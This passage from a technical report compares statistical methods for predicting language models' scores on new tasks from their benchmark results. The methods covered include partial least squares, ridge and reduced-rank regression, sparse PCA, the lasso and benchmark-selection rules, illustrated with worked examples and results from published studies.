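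Maia Polo and colleagues also compared Sloth and PCA on the usual use of capability vectors, which is predicting a new task for a model with known benchmark scores. They fitted the same kind of S-shaped regression to three Sloth skills and to three PCA components. The new tasks were HumanEval, which tests programming, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, and the withheld models were versions of Llama 3 70B. The prediction errors were similar. On the models used for fitting, Sloth matched the programming scores better and PCA matched the emotional intelligence scores better. With only two tasks and two closely related models, the comparison can rule out only a very large difference between the methods.

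Some criticism of PCA in this literature concerns forecasting an untrained model's performance from its training compute. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) write that Ruan and colleagues' approach fits poorly and predicts weakly because every combination of model family and benchmark has its own scaling coefficient. This is a real difficulty for such forecasts, but it does not affect forecasts made from a capability vector, which use the same coefficients for all families.

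Cai and colleagues' method extends Sloth. It treats the family constants as draws from a normal distribution, which pulls the estimate for a family with only one or two known models towards the average. It also gives prediction intervals, which neither Sloth nor the PCA method offers. The analyst resolves the rotation problem by naming in advance some benchmarks that each measure a single skill. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, provided that the model is correct. This does not guarantee accurate predictions for a new family when the data cover only a few dozen.

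The research group can try the simplest of these ideas without new software, by adding log size to its regression as a predictor. As with an extra component, the group should keep this predictor only if the errors on withheld results clearly fall. It will also need a parameter count for every model it wants to predict, which may rule out the idea for commercial models.

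## Supervised reduction: choosing directions by what they predict

PCA and factor analysis choose directions without using results from the target task. The research group has fifteen results on its new test, but so far it has used them only to fit a regression on directions that were already fixed. Supervised reduction uses such results, or results on similar tasks, to choose the directions.

Adragni and Cook give one formula that covers several of these methods. The analyst picks directions, computes each model's score along them and runs an ordinary regression on those scores. In principal component regression, the directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S. In partial least squares, they are C, SC, S²C and so on, where C is the vector of covariances between the benchmarks and the target.

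### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that has the largest squared covariance with the target, again using weights of unit length. That squared covariance is the variance of the weighted sum, times its squared correlation with the target, times the target's own variance, which is fixed. PCA maximises the variance and ordinary regression maximises the correlation, so PLS is a compromise between them. The procedure is short:

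1. Standardise the benchmark scores and the target results.
2. Give each benchmark a weight proportional to its covariance with the target, and scale the weights to unit length.
3. Compute each model's score along this direction and fit the target to it by least squares.
4. If one direction is not enough, subtract from the benchmark scores the part that it accounts for, and repeat.

The earlier target was 0.6 times the first standardised component plus 0.8 times the second, in the table where two benchmarks correlate at 0.8. Its covariances with the benchmarks are 0.82 and 0.32. Scaling these to unit length gives the weights 0.93 and 0.36.

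| Direction | Weights on benchmarks 1 and 2 | Variance | Share of target explained | Variance × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.80 | 36% | 0.65 |
| First PLS direction | 0.93, 0.36 | 1.54 | 50.5% | 0.78 |
| Benchmark 1 alone | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 68% | 0.68 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.86, −0.51 | 0.29 | 100% | 0.29 |

PLS explains about 50% of the target, compared with 36% for the first principal component. On the models used for fitting, PLS always explains at least as much of the target as that component does, because it maximises the product of a direction's variance and the share of the target it explains, and no direction has more variance than the first principal component.

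But PLS still favours high-variance directions. It adds benchmark 2 because that benchmark correlates positively with the target on its own, whereas the best formula subtracts it. PLS therefore predicts the target less well here than benchmark 1 alone. It also predicts that model D will do much better than model B (0.67 against −0.67), although B does better on the target.

A second PLS direction would fix this, but so would a second principal component, because any two directions in a two-benchmark table give the same forecasts as the full regression. *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, an example in the scikit-learn software documentation, illustrates the same point with 500 simulated cases and two predictors. The target is the second principal component plus noise. On withheld cases, one principal component explains none of the target's variance (R² =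 −0.03), one PLS direction explains 66% and two principal components explain 67%. PLS does better there than in the benchmark example because the target is almost unrelated to the first component, which therefore has little influence on the PLS direction.

### Screening out unrelated benchmarks

In 2006 the statistician Eric Bair and colleagues proposed another method, supervised principal components. The analyst computes each benchmark's correlation with the target, drops the benchmarks whose correlation is below a threshold, and runs PCA on the rest. The analyst chooses the threshold by cross-validation, repeatedly withholding some of the known results and predicting them.

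In the two-benchmark example, a threshold of 0.5 drops benchmark 2 and explains 68% of the target. A threshold of 0.3 keeps both benchmarks, so the method becomes ordinary PCA and explains 36%. No threshold explains more than 68%, because screening tests each benchmark separately, which doesn't show that subtracting benchmark 2 would help.

Screening works better when irrelevant benchmarks dominate the table. Suppose the target depends only on A in the earlier table with benchmarks A, B, C and a near-copy of C. The first principal component explains 20% of the part of the target that the benchmarks can predict. Screening with a threshold that keeps A and B raises this to 65%, and the first PLS direction explains 84%.

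Bair and colleagues had gene activity data in mind, where a table may have thousands of columns, most of them unrelated to the target. In tables of AI benchmarks, by contrast, nearly every column correlates with nearly every target. With twelve benchmarks, screening may remove few, and fifteen results are too few to determine reliably which to remove.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression, one of the earlier baselines, keeps every direction but multiplies each component's ordinary regression coefficient by λ/(λ + k), where k is the penalty strength. The other methods also in effect multiply these coefficients, so they are easy to compare on the same target.

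| Method | Multiplier, first component | Multiplier, second component | Share of target explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principal component | 1 | 0 | 36% |
| One PLS direction | 1.17 | 0.13 | 50.5% |
| Ridge, k = 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 51% |
| Ridge, k = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Using one PLS direction makes the first component's coefficient too large and shrinks the second almost to zero. Ridge regression with a mild penalty keeps half of the second coefficient. As the penalty k grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so they point in the first PLS direction.

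Ordinary regression predicts best here only because the example has no noise. With twelve benchmarks and fifteen randomly chosen models, its expected squared error on new models would be about fourteen times the variance that the benchmarks cannot explain. Some shrinking is therefore essential, and the analyst can choose k by cross-validation.

Ridge regression also predicted best in an older comparison on many kinds of data, which Frank and Friedman published in 1993, according to *The Effects of Flipped Classrooms in Higher Education* (2025). PLS came next, followed by principal component regression, picking a subset of predictors, and ordinary regression, though the first three often differed only marginally. Frank and Friedman attributed ridge's lead to its smoother shrinking.

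### Reduced-rank regression: the same directions for many targets

Ridge regression and PLS normally fit one target at a time. Reduced-rank regression, which Alan Izenman described in 1975, finds a few directions that together predict many targets. If X holds the benchmark scores and Y the results on all the targets, the method chooses matrices A and B to minimise the total squared error when XAB is used to predict Y. Each of A's k columns is a direction in the benchmark scores, and B holds each target's weights on those directions. As *DUALVIEW* (2026) explains, all targets share the same k weighted sums of the benchmark scores but combine them differently.

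Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, use a version with a ridge penalty. Applied to benchmarks, it would work as follows:

1. Use ridge regression to predict each target from the benchmarks.
2. Put the predictions in a table with one row per AI model and one column per target.
3. Find the k leading components of this table of predictions.
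4. Rewrite each component as a weighted sum of benchmark scores. These weights are the shared directions.

The method is therefore close to running PCA on the predicted results instead of the benchmark scores. It still maximises variance, but only the part of the targets' variance that the benchmark scores can predict.

Suppose one target is the usual mixture, 0.6 of the first standardised component plus 0.8 of the second, and another is the first component alone. Reduced-rank regression with k = 1 picks a direction between them, 0.89 of the first component plus 0.45 of the second, which explains 80% of the variance in each target. The first principal component explains 36% of the variance in the mixture and 100% in the other target. With one target, reduced-rank regression is the same as ordinary regression, or ridge regression if it has a penalty, so it is useful only when there are several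 targets.

### What fifteen results can support

To find its first direction, PLS must estimate twelve covariances from the group's fifteen results. If a benchmark's true correlation with the new test is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, so an estimate of 0.45 or 0.75 would be no surprise.

Searching for the direction that best predicts a target will find an apparent relationship even when none exists. Suppose the twelve benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other and the target is noise. On average, the first PLS direction will appear to explain 48% of the variance in the fifteen results, compared with 7% for a direction fixed in advance. With fifty-five results, the first PLS direction will still appear to explain 18%. The percentage is lower when the benchmarks are strongly correlated, because there are fewer distinct directions to search, but the fit on the models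 used to choose a direction always overstates how well it will predict new ones.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* uses ridge regression to predict an AI model's score on one benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others, and shows how the accuracy of these predictions depends on the number of models. The models process both images and text, and the errors are averages in percentage points.

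| Benchmark predicted | 4 training models | 16 training models | 64 training models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| ScienceQA | 11.7 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| TextVQA | 16.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| BLINK | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

With 16 models, close to the research group's fifteen, the errors are 18% to 32% higher than with 64. That increase is moderate, so ridge regression is usable at this size. The new test may be harder to predict than these four benchmarks, which all use question answering, much like the predictors.

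Tuning can also make the capability vector worse at predicting other tasks, which matters if the group wants to reuse it. Suppose a second new task mirrors the usual target, with 0.6 of the first component and −0.8 of the second, so that models strong on benchmark 2 do better on it. The PLS direction tuned to the original target explains only 23% of the variance in this task, while the first principal component still explains 36%.

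### Practice targets and why they must vary

One remedy is to choose the directions on many practice targets, which are tasks with known results, and then keep them fixed. The fifteen results on the new test then have to determine only two or three weights. For the research group, the practice targets could be other agent tests that some of its fifty-five models have taken. (If all fifty-five had taken one of these tests, the group could simply add it to the score table as another benchmark.) The plan would be:

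1. Collect results on as many practice targets as possible.
2. Set some practice targets aside, and use reduced-rank regression on the others to choose two directions. Each target's ridge regression can use whichever models have taken that test.
3. For each target set aside, fit the two weights to fifteen models and predict the rest.
4. Compare the errors with those from two principal components and from ridge regression on all twelve benchmarks.

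The comparison in step 4 is fair only if the held-out targets were not used to choose the directions. If the principal components predict those targets equally well, the group has no reason to prefer the supervised directions.

The variety of the practice targets matters as much as their number. If every practice target depends only on the first component, reduced-rank regression can learn nothing about the second, even from a thousand targets. It will then explain 36% of the usual target, the same as PCA.

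*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) turns this observation into a theorem. It assumes that every task depends on the same r directions, but with its own weights. In the linear case, task diversity is ν, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where A here is the table of those weights, with one row for each of the t practice tasks. ν is zero if there is a direction that no practice task uses.

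For the two practice targets in the reduced-rank example, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, so ν is 0.2. It would be zero if the targets were identical, and 0.5 if each depended on a different component, which is the maximum for two targets with unit-length weights.

For tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, their bound on the extra error for a new task, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

(1/ν) × (√(dr²/nt) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m).

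Here d is the number of original predictors, n is the number of results per practice task, and m is the number of results on the new task. The bound divides the error from learning the directions by ν, so that term is 2.5 times as large when ν is 0.2 as when it is 0.5. The benefit of having already learned the directions is that the last term depends on r instead of d. More practice tasks cannot reduce that term, because the new task still has only m results.

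The research group can't calculate its actual error from the formula, because the missing constants are large. The theory also assumes a fresh sample for every practice task, but the group would use the same fifty-five models for all of them. A newer paper, *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), extends the condition to a wider class of problems, still requiring the practice tasks to use every shared direction.

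Variety can also do harm if it comes from outside the shared directions. *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) models each task's weights as deviating from the shared directions by a random amount with variance φ. The shared directions then account for k/(k + φ(p − k)) of the variance in the weights, where k is the number of shared directions and p is the number of predictors. With twelve benchmarks and two shared directions, this fraction is 67% when φ is 0.1 and 29% when φ is 0.5. How well one can recover the shared directions depends on this fraction, the number of tasks and the number of results per task.

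Datta and colleagues call φ "task diversity" and want less of it, while Tripuraneni and colleagues want more diversity. The results are compatible because Datta and colleagues mean variety outside the shared directions, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues mean variety within them. The group should therefore look for practice tests that differ in which relevant skills they require most, and leave out tests that have little to do with computer work.

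Some later theoretical results do not assume that tasks are diverse. *Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves one for a learner that meets tasks one after another and chooses which actions to try in each. A forecaster with a fixed set of practice results cannot make such choices, so it cannot collect evidence about a direction that the practice tasks missed.

### Few studies use benchmark scores

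No published study appears to compare PLS, supervised principal components or reduced-rank regression with PCA on withheld AI benchmarks. Only ridge regression is common in this literature, and it is mostly used to predict new models' scores on known tasks, rather than scores on new tasks. Bowyer and colleagues use it to predict a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few of the questions. *SimBA* uses it to predict a new model's scores on known datasets. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses it to predict new models' scores on six benchmarks, but from text probabilities instead of other benchmark scores. It describes each of 996 models by the probability the model assigns to each text in a fixed set.

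The earlier experiment by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, ridge regression predicted full benchmark scores about one point more accurately than PCA. The advantage was similar on stronger models, but both methods predicted those models' scores poorly.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses PLS to relate a model's reasoning accuracy at successive training checkpoints to vectors that summarise the changes in its parameters. It uses a single PLS direction and measures the fit by R². Such vectors typically have thousands of entries, far more than there are checkpoints. A PLS direction can then fit even random accuracies almost perfectly, so a high R² on the checkpoints used to fit it would be weak evidence that the relation is real.

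Matrix completion, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos use to fill in a score table, is partly supervised. The research group could add its new test as a thirteenth column with forty gaps, and the fifteen known results would help determine the factors. But they would be only 15 of 675 known scores, so they would barely change the factors.

### Evidence from activations inside models

Researchers have compared supervised and unsupervised directions more directly on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. Each text produces thousands of them, so predicting something from them is a similar problem, with texts in place of models and activations in place of benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, concludes that PCA generally performs worse than simple supervised methods, but adds that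 supervised methods need labelled examples and cannot discover features that nobody thought to label.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a large gap in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They had three chat models play 30 characters in long conversations, then tried to identify the character from the activations by finding the most similar conversations whose character was known. They measured similarity using all the activations, ten supervised directions from a linear classifier trained on other conversations, and ten principal components. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification.

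| Chat model | All activations | Ten supervised directions | Ten principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

PCA never improved on the full set of activations, even with 50 components. The advantage of supervision depended on the task, however. When the task was to predict the sentiment of single sentences, supervised directions did slightly worse than the full activations in two of the three models, and their lead over PCA shrank sharply. That experiment also had fewer training examples and less room for improvement. For a forecaster, the main limitation is that the withheld conversations involved the same 30 characters as the training ones. The test therefore covered only new examples of a known task, which is where supervision should do best.

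Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, report a result that seems to favour PCA. They looked for a direction that separates rhetorical questions from genuine ones, and found that keeping only 64 principal components changed the separation score by less than one percentage point. This is partly because 64 components keep much more than ten do, and partly because of the method they checked, which subtracts the average activations for genuine questions from the average for rhetorical ones. This gives the same direction as the first step of PLS without standardising. That direction tends to favour high-variance components, so it loses little when the low-variance ones are removed. Yao and colleagues do not report the same check for their trained classifiers, which were often more accurate and might have lost more.

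The study also tests whether a direction tuned to one dataset works on another. The directions learned from Twitter and Reddit questions were far from parallel, with a cosine of about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same direction. Each still separated the other dataset's questions with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for classifiers trained on that dataset. But the two directions often gave different questions the highest rhetorical scores. The questions in the top fifth for both directions were often fewer than 20% of those in the top fifth for either. A direction learned from one dataset can therefore score fairly well on another on average and still be unreliable for the extreme cases, which in forecasting would be the strongest models.

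Paris and Finn's work comes closest to the plan with practice targets. They predicted people's brain responses to speech from a language model's activations for the same words, once with reduced-rank regression and once with PCA. In recordings from nine people listening to a podcast, reduced-rank regression needed 20 directions on average to come within 1% of its best accuracy, while PCA generally needed hundreds. With few directions, reduced-rank regression often predicted better than ridge regression on all the activations, but PCA did not.

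Paris and Finn then learned the directions from all participants but one, and fitted new weights for the person left out. Tens of directions were again enough, far fewer than PCA needed. The withheld targets were new this time, though closely related to the practice targets because they were another listener's responses to the same story. They also tested the directions on a different dataset, with other people, other speech and sometimes another recording method. The directions worked less well there than ones learned on that dataset, but for every pair of datasets they still worked better than transferred principal components.

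Some of that loss may have come from the change in speech rather than the change in targets. Principal components, which depend only on the words, also transferred worse between datasets, and the two losses correlated at 0.58. Directions learned from older AI models could similarly transfer worse to a new generation, even if the practice targets were well chosen.

A table with twelve benchmarks has at most twelve directions, so the gap between 20 directions and hundreds cannot arise there. PCA on activations fails mainly because thousands of columns contain many high-variance directions unrelated to the target. With twelve benchmarks, an analyst can keep three or four components and lose little, so the research group will probably gain less from supervision than these studies suggest. With fifteen results, it also has far less data for choosing directions. Ridge regression on all twelve benchmarks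 is the safer supervised method to try first, because it needs no practice targets and has only one setting to choose.

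## Sparse components: using few benchmarks at a time

Ridge regression, like PCA, gives some weight to every benchmark, so the research group must run all twelve on a new model before it can predict anything. A direction with twelve weights is also hard to name. Sparse PCA looks for high-variance directions that use only a few benchmarks.

### Limiting the number of weights

The first sparse component solves the usual PCA problem with one extra condition, as in Mackey (2008), *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*:

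maximise wᵀSw, subject to wᵀw = 1 and at most s non-zero weights.

For any set of s benchmarks, the best weights are those of ordinary PCA on that set alone, so the hard part is choosing the set.

In the earlier example of two mathematics tests and two language tests, tests of the same subject correlate at 0.64 and tests of different subjects at 0.18. Each sparse component here may use two tests.

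| Component | Weight on each mathematics test | Weight on each language test | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Second principal component | 0.5 | −0.5 | 32% |
| First sparse component | 0.71 | 0 | 41% |
| Second sparse component | 0 | 0.71 | 41% |

Making a single component sparse reduces the variance it explains by 9 percentage points. With two components, the sparse pair explains as much variance as the ordinary pair and gives the same forecasts, because both pairs span the same space. The two sparse components are correlated, however, at 0.22. Rotating factors can also simplify the weights, though it rarely makes them exactly zero.

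### The regression version

*Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006) presents a method for finding sparse components through a series of regressions. It uses the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Ridge regression's squared penalty is negligible for a weight of 0.01, so it doesn't push that weight all the way to zero. The lasso's penalty grows at the same rate from zero upwards, so a benchmark gets a weight of exactly zero if raising its weight would reduce the error more slowly than it increases the penalty.

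Let X be the table of standardised scores. Each column of B holds the weights for one component, so XB contains the models' component scores. A second matrix, A, turns those back into benchmark scores. The method minimises

‖X − XBAᵀ‖² + r × (sum of squared weights in B) + Σⱼ tⱼ × (sum of absolute weights in column j of B),

subject to AᵀA = I, where r and the tⱼ set the strength of the penalties. This is reduced-rank regression with the benchmarks as their own targets, plus penalties. Zou and colleagues prove that when every tⱼ is zero, the columns of B point along the ordinary principal components. The procedure alternates between the two matrices:

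1. Start with A equal to the weights of the first few principal components.
2. For each column of A, compute every model's score along it, then predict that score from the benchmarks with both penalties. The resulting weights become a column of B.
3. Keep B fixed and find the A that best reconstructs the table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.
5. Scale each column of B to unit length.

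*Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* (2022) proves that this algorithm converges to a stationary point, where further steps no longer change the solution, but that solution may not be the best one.

The standard test case is a table of 13 measurements on each of 180 pit props, the timbers that hold up mine roofs. Because sparse components can be correlated, Zou and colleagues calculate the total variance explained by counting only the part of each component that the earlier ones do not predict.

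| Component | Measurements used | Variance, sparse | Variance, ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 28.0% | 32.4% |
| Second | 4 | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| Third | 4 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| Fourth to sixth | 1 each | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| All six | 18 weights instead of 78 | 75.8% | 86.9% |

A cruder method is to run ordinary PCA and set the smallest weights to zero. With the same number of nonzero weights in each component, this kept 71.9% of the variance. It can also keep the wrong variables. In an artificial example with ten measurements, it dropped two of the four that should have defined the first component and kept two that merely correlated with them. But on a table of 16,063 genes in 144 tissue samples, it did slightly better than the regression method. Zou and colleagues dropped 97.5% of the genes in that table, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 46% to 40%.

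### Where greediness has a cost

Ordinary PCA can find its components one at a time without losing any explained variance, but sparse PCA can lose a lot this way. Suppose there are four tests, and each component may use two of them. Law and logic correlate at 0.65. Reading and law correlate at 0.6, as do logic and mathematics. Reading and logic correlate at 0.3, as do law and mathematics. Reading and mathematics correlate at 0.1.

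| Method | First component | Second component | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Law and logic (1.65) | Reading and mathematics (1.10) | 69% |
| Chosen together | Reading and law (1.60) | Logic and mathematics (1.60) | 80% |

The greedy search picks law and logic for the first component because that pair has the most variance, which leaves two tests with little in common for the second. A first component with slightly less variance would have allowed a much better second one.

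Finding even one sparse component is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The research group could check all 220 ways to choose three benchmarks from twelve, but nobody could check every set of 100 questions from 60,000. *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (Chan, Papailliopoulos and Rubinstein, 2015) shows that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a result within some small percentage of the best one. *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports* (2026) reports that choosing two components that may share benchmarks is NP-hard even when the table has only two underlying dimensions. If the number of dimensions is fixed, though, an algorithm can get as close to the best answer as the analyst likes in a reasonable time.

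Mackey identified another problem in the way many sparse methods move from one component to the next. They use a common PCA shortcut, subtracting the component's contribution from the covariance matrix. This is valid only if the component is a true eigenvector, which sparse components usually are not. In Mackey's example, two variables have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and the sparse component uses only the first variable. The shortcut reduces the first variance to 0 but leaves the covariance at 1, so the new matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.62, a negative variance. Subtracting the component from every row of the score table, as in the PCA procedure described earlier, avoids this.

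On the pit props data, with at most four measurements per component, the shortcut kept 73.4% of the variance in six components, while the best alternatives kept about 79%. One of those alternatives is designed to add as much new variance as possible at each step. It kept more variance than another method after two components (39.6% versus 38.6%) but less after six (78.9% versus 79.3%).

### Naming, cost and stability

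Sparse components are easier to interpret. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) extracts four from word counts in New York Times articles, and each is a short list of words on a recognisable theme.

A component's name can still mislead, because a benchmark with zero weight may correlate strongly with the component. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* warns against treating the weights that compute a component as if they were loadings. In the table of eight benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.75, a component made from any two correlates at 0.80 with each of the other six. If those two were mathematics tests, calling the component "mathematics" would be wrong, because it measures general performance almost as well as it does mathematics.

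Scoring a new model on a sparse component also takes fewer benchmarks, but scoring it on several components takes every benchmark that any of them uses. Zou and colleagues' six components together use all 13 measurements, so anyone who needs all six components still has to take every measurement. An analyst who wants to run fewer benchmarks can restrict every component to the same small set, a variant called row-sparse PCA.

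The statistical case for sparsity is strongest when the columns are individual test questions, which can far outnumber the models. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Principal Components Analysis in High Dimensions*, showed that ordinary PCA can then estimate the first component badly however many models there are, if the number of questions grows in proportion. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives their formula for a single component. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions approaches

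(ω² − c) / (ω² + cω),

or zero if ω² is less than c. Here c is the number of questions per model, and ω is the component's variance relative to the noise on one question. A value of 1 means a perfect estimate and 0 means the estimate has nothing to do with the true direction.

Suppose 55 models answer 1,100 questions, and a skill accounts for 10% of the variance on 50 of the questions and none on the rest, with equal noise on every question. Then c is 20, ω is 5.6, and the formula gives 0.08. An analyst who knew which 50 questions depended on the skill could run PCA on those alone, which lowers c to 0.9 and raises the result to 0.83. A skill that affected all 1,100 questions equally would have a much larger ω, and ordinary PCA on the full set would find it.

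In practice the analyst has to find the 50 questions first. Johnstone and Lu keep the variables with the largest variances, which would work poorly here because the variance of a right-or-wrong question depends mainly on its difficulty. The research group's table of twelve benchmarks has a c of only 0.2, so there is little need to select variables there.

These advantages don't make a component relevant to a target. In the table with benchmarks A, B, C and a near-copy of C, the best component with two nonzero weights uses C and its copy. It captures 49% of the variance, nearly as much as the first principal component's 54%. But its correlation with A is only 0.20, compared with 0.44 for the first principal component, so it would predict a target resembling A even worse.

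### The lasso and sparse partial least squares

The lasso can also predict a target directly, which makes it both sparse and supervised. For the earlier target, which depends positively on benchmark 1 and negatively on benchmark 2, the lasso chooses the weights that minimise half the average squared error plus k times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Penalty k | Weight on benchmark 1 | Weight on benchmark 2 | Share of target explained |
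|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | −0.45 | 90% |
| 0 | 1.58 | −0.95 | 100% |

With a mild penalty, the lasso gives benchmark 2 the negative weight that it needs, which screening and the first PLS direction did not.

The lasso's choice of benchmarks is unreliable when they correlate strongly. A slight difference in the fifteen results could decide whether C or its copy gets the weight. This would hardly change the forecasts, but it would change which benchmark appears to matter. As Zou and colleagues note, the lasso also cannot select more variables than there are results. This limit does not affect a choice among twelve benchmarks, but if the group were choosing from thousands of questions, it could select at most fifteen.

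Sparse PLS applies the same idea to directions. Ordinary PLS gives almost every variable some weight, so *Sparse partial least squares regression for simultaneous dimension reduction and variable selection* (2010) searches for directions that give some variables no weight. In a simple version, the analyst moves each benchmark's covariance with the target towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if it would change sign. If the target depends only on A, the covariances with A, B, C and the copy are 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.75, 0.05, 0 and 0. This direction explains over 99% of what the benchmarks can predict, compared with 84% for ordinary PLS and 20% for the first principal component.

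For the target that needs a negative weight on benchmark 2, this version does no better than screening, because the target's covariance with benchmark 2 is positive and shrinking cannot make it negative. Readability may be a better reason to use the method than accuracy. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) uses sparse PLS to relate the numbers that represent a word's meaning to ratings of how pleasant the word is. Its stated aim is to make more directions readable, not to match the fit of ordinary PLS.

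### Choosing a few benchmarks or questions

Most work on AI benchmarks selects benchmarks or questions directly instead of using sparse components, which changes the objective. If the group could run only two of A, B, C and the copy of C, then C and its copy would account for 52% of the variance in all four, while A and C would account for 75%. Sparse PCA selects C and its copy because they are similar, but a good subset needs benchmarks that predict the ones left out.

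*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared selection rules on 11 score tables. One rule, facility location, finds each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark and sums these correlations. At each step, it adds the benchmark that raises the sum most. A PCA-based rule picks the benchmarks that best span the leading components. The table shows how well five selected benchmarks could predict withheld models' scores on the remaining benchmarks, measured as the share of variance explained.

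| Score table | Facility location | PCA-based picks | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| 56 text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| 114 pooled benchmarks, 118 models | 61% | 48% | 56% |
| 49 benchmarks, 83 models | 5% | 6% | 12% |

Across all 11 tables, facility location was significantly better than the PCA-based rule in 17 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. On the pooled benchmarks, the PCA-based picks did worse on average than random ones. They correlated with each other at only 0.22, compared with 0.48 for random picks, which suggests that the rule tends to pick unusual benchmarks that give little information about the rest. The last two tables are only about a third full, and in the last one too few models share scores to estimate the correlations, so no rule clearly beat chance.

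Other researchers select questions within a benchmark. *SparseEval* (2026) limits the number of non-zero weights, as sparse PCA does, but chooses them to reproduce the full benchmark score. Bowyer and colleagues tried the lasso, raising the penalty until the required number of questions was left. The lasso predicted less accurately than a two-step method. The first step greedily picks questions that are informative about the total score but not about each other, and the second fits a form of ridge regression that also uses pairs of questions. The two-step method needed about 30 training models. With very few models, questions chosen to represent the whole benchmark gave smaller errors.

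*Scales++* (2025) selects questions by their properties instead of by past models' answers. Using 0.25% of the questions, it predicts full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard with an average error of 3.2 points. An error this large matters most when models have similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds that small subsets consistently separate models with 7 billion parameters from those with 70 billion, but do not always preserve the ranking of models of the same size.

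In the experiment most relevant to predicting a new task, Smola withheld a group of related benchmarks, chose five of the others without using the group's scores, and used those five to predict the group's scores. On the text-embedding tasks, benchmarks chosen by facility location explained 67% of the variance in the withheld scores, and randomly chosen ones explained 68%. On the pooled benchmarks, both explained 28%. Careful selection helped only where one general factor linked all the groups, as with the MMLU subjects, and then by one or two percentage points. When the selection rule could use earlier models' scores on the withheld group as targets, but still could not choose benchmarks from that group, the variance explained rose to 71% on the text-embedding tasks and 37% on the pooled benchmarks, though the gain on the pooled benchmarks could be due to chance.

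## Predicting a task on which no model has been scored

All the methods described so far learn from correlations between scores, so they cannot forecast a task until some models have been scored on it. Before then, a forecaster has the models' capability vectors but doesn't know how much the task depends on each component. With three components and a constant, the formula for a new task has four adjustable numbers, so four results would be just enough to calculate them, with none left to check the fit.

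One could guess that general ability helps on the new task, in which case models D and E in the invented table should usually beat A and B. This predicts only the models' order, which could be the same on a task where the best model scores 5% and on one where the worst scores 90%. It also doesn't rank D against E. They tie on the first component, so which of them does better depends on the sign of the task's weight on the second component, and the old scores contain no information about that sign.

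Using the weights from a similar task is a better guess. HumanEval had the largest weight in both of Ruan and colleagues' agent formulas, so a third agent benchmark from that period might well have had a similar formula. But without scores, someone has to judge which tasks are similar by looking at the questions.

### Rating what each question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) turns this kind of judgement into a procedure. It defines 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. They are "atypicality", which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in public before, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent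 person would need. A nineteenth number, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each question on each scale. Its prompt describes levels 0 to 5, with three example questions per level, and it reasons step by step before giving a whole number, where 5 means 5 or above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings.

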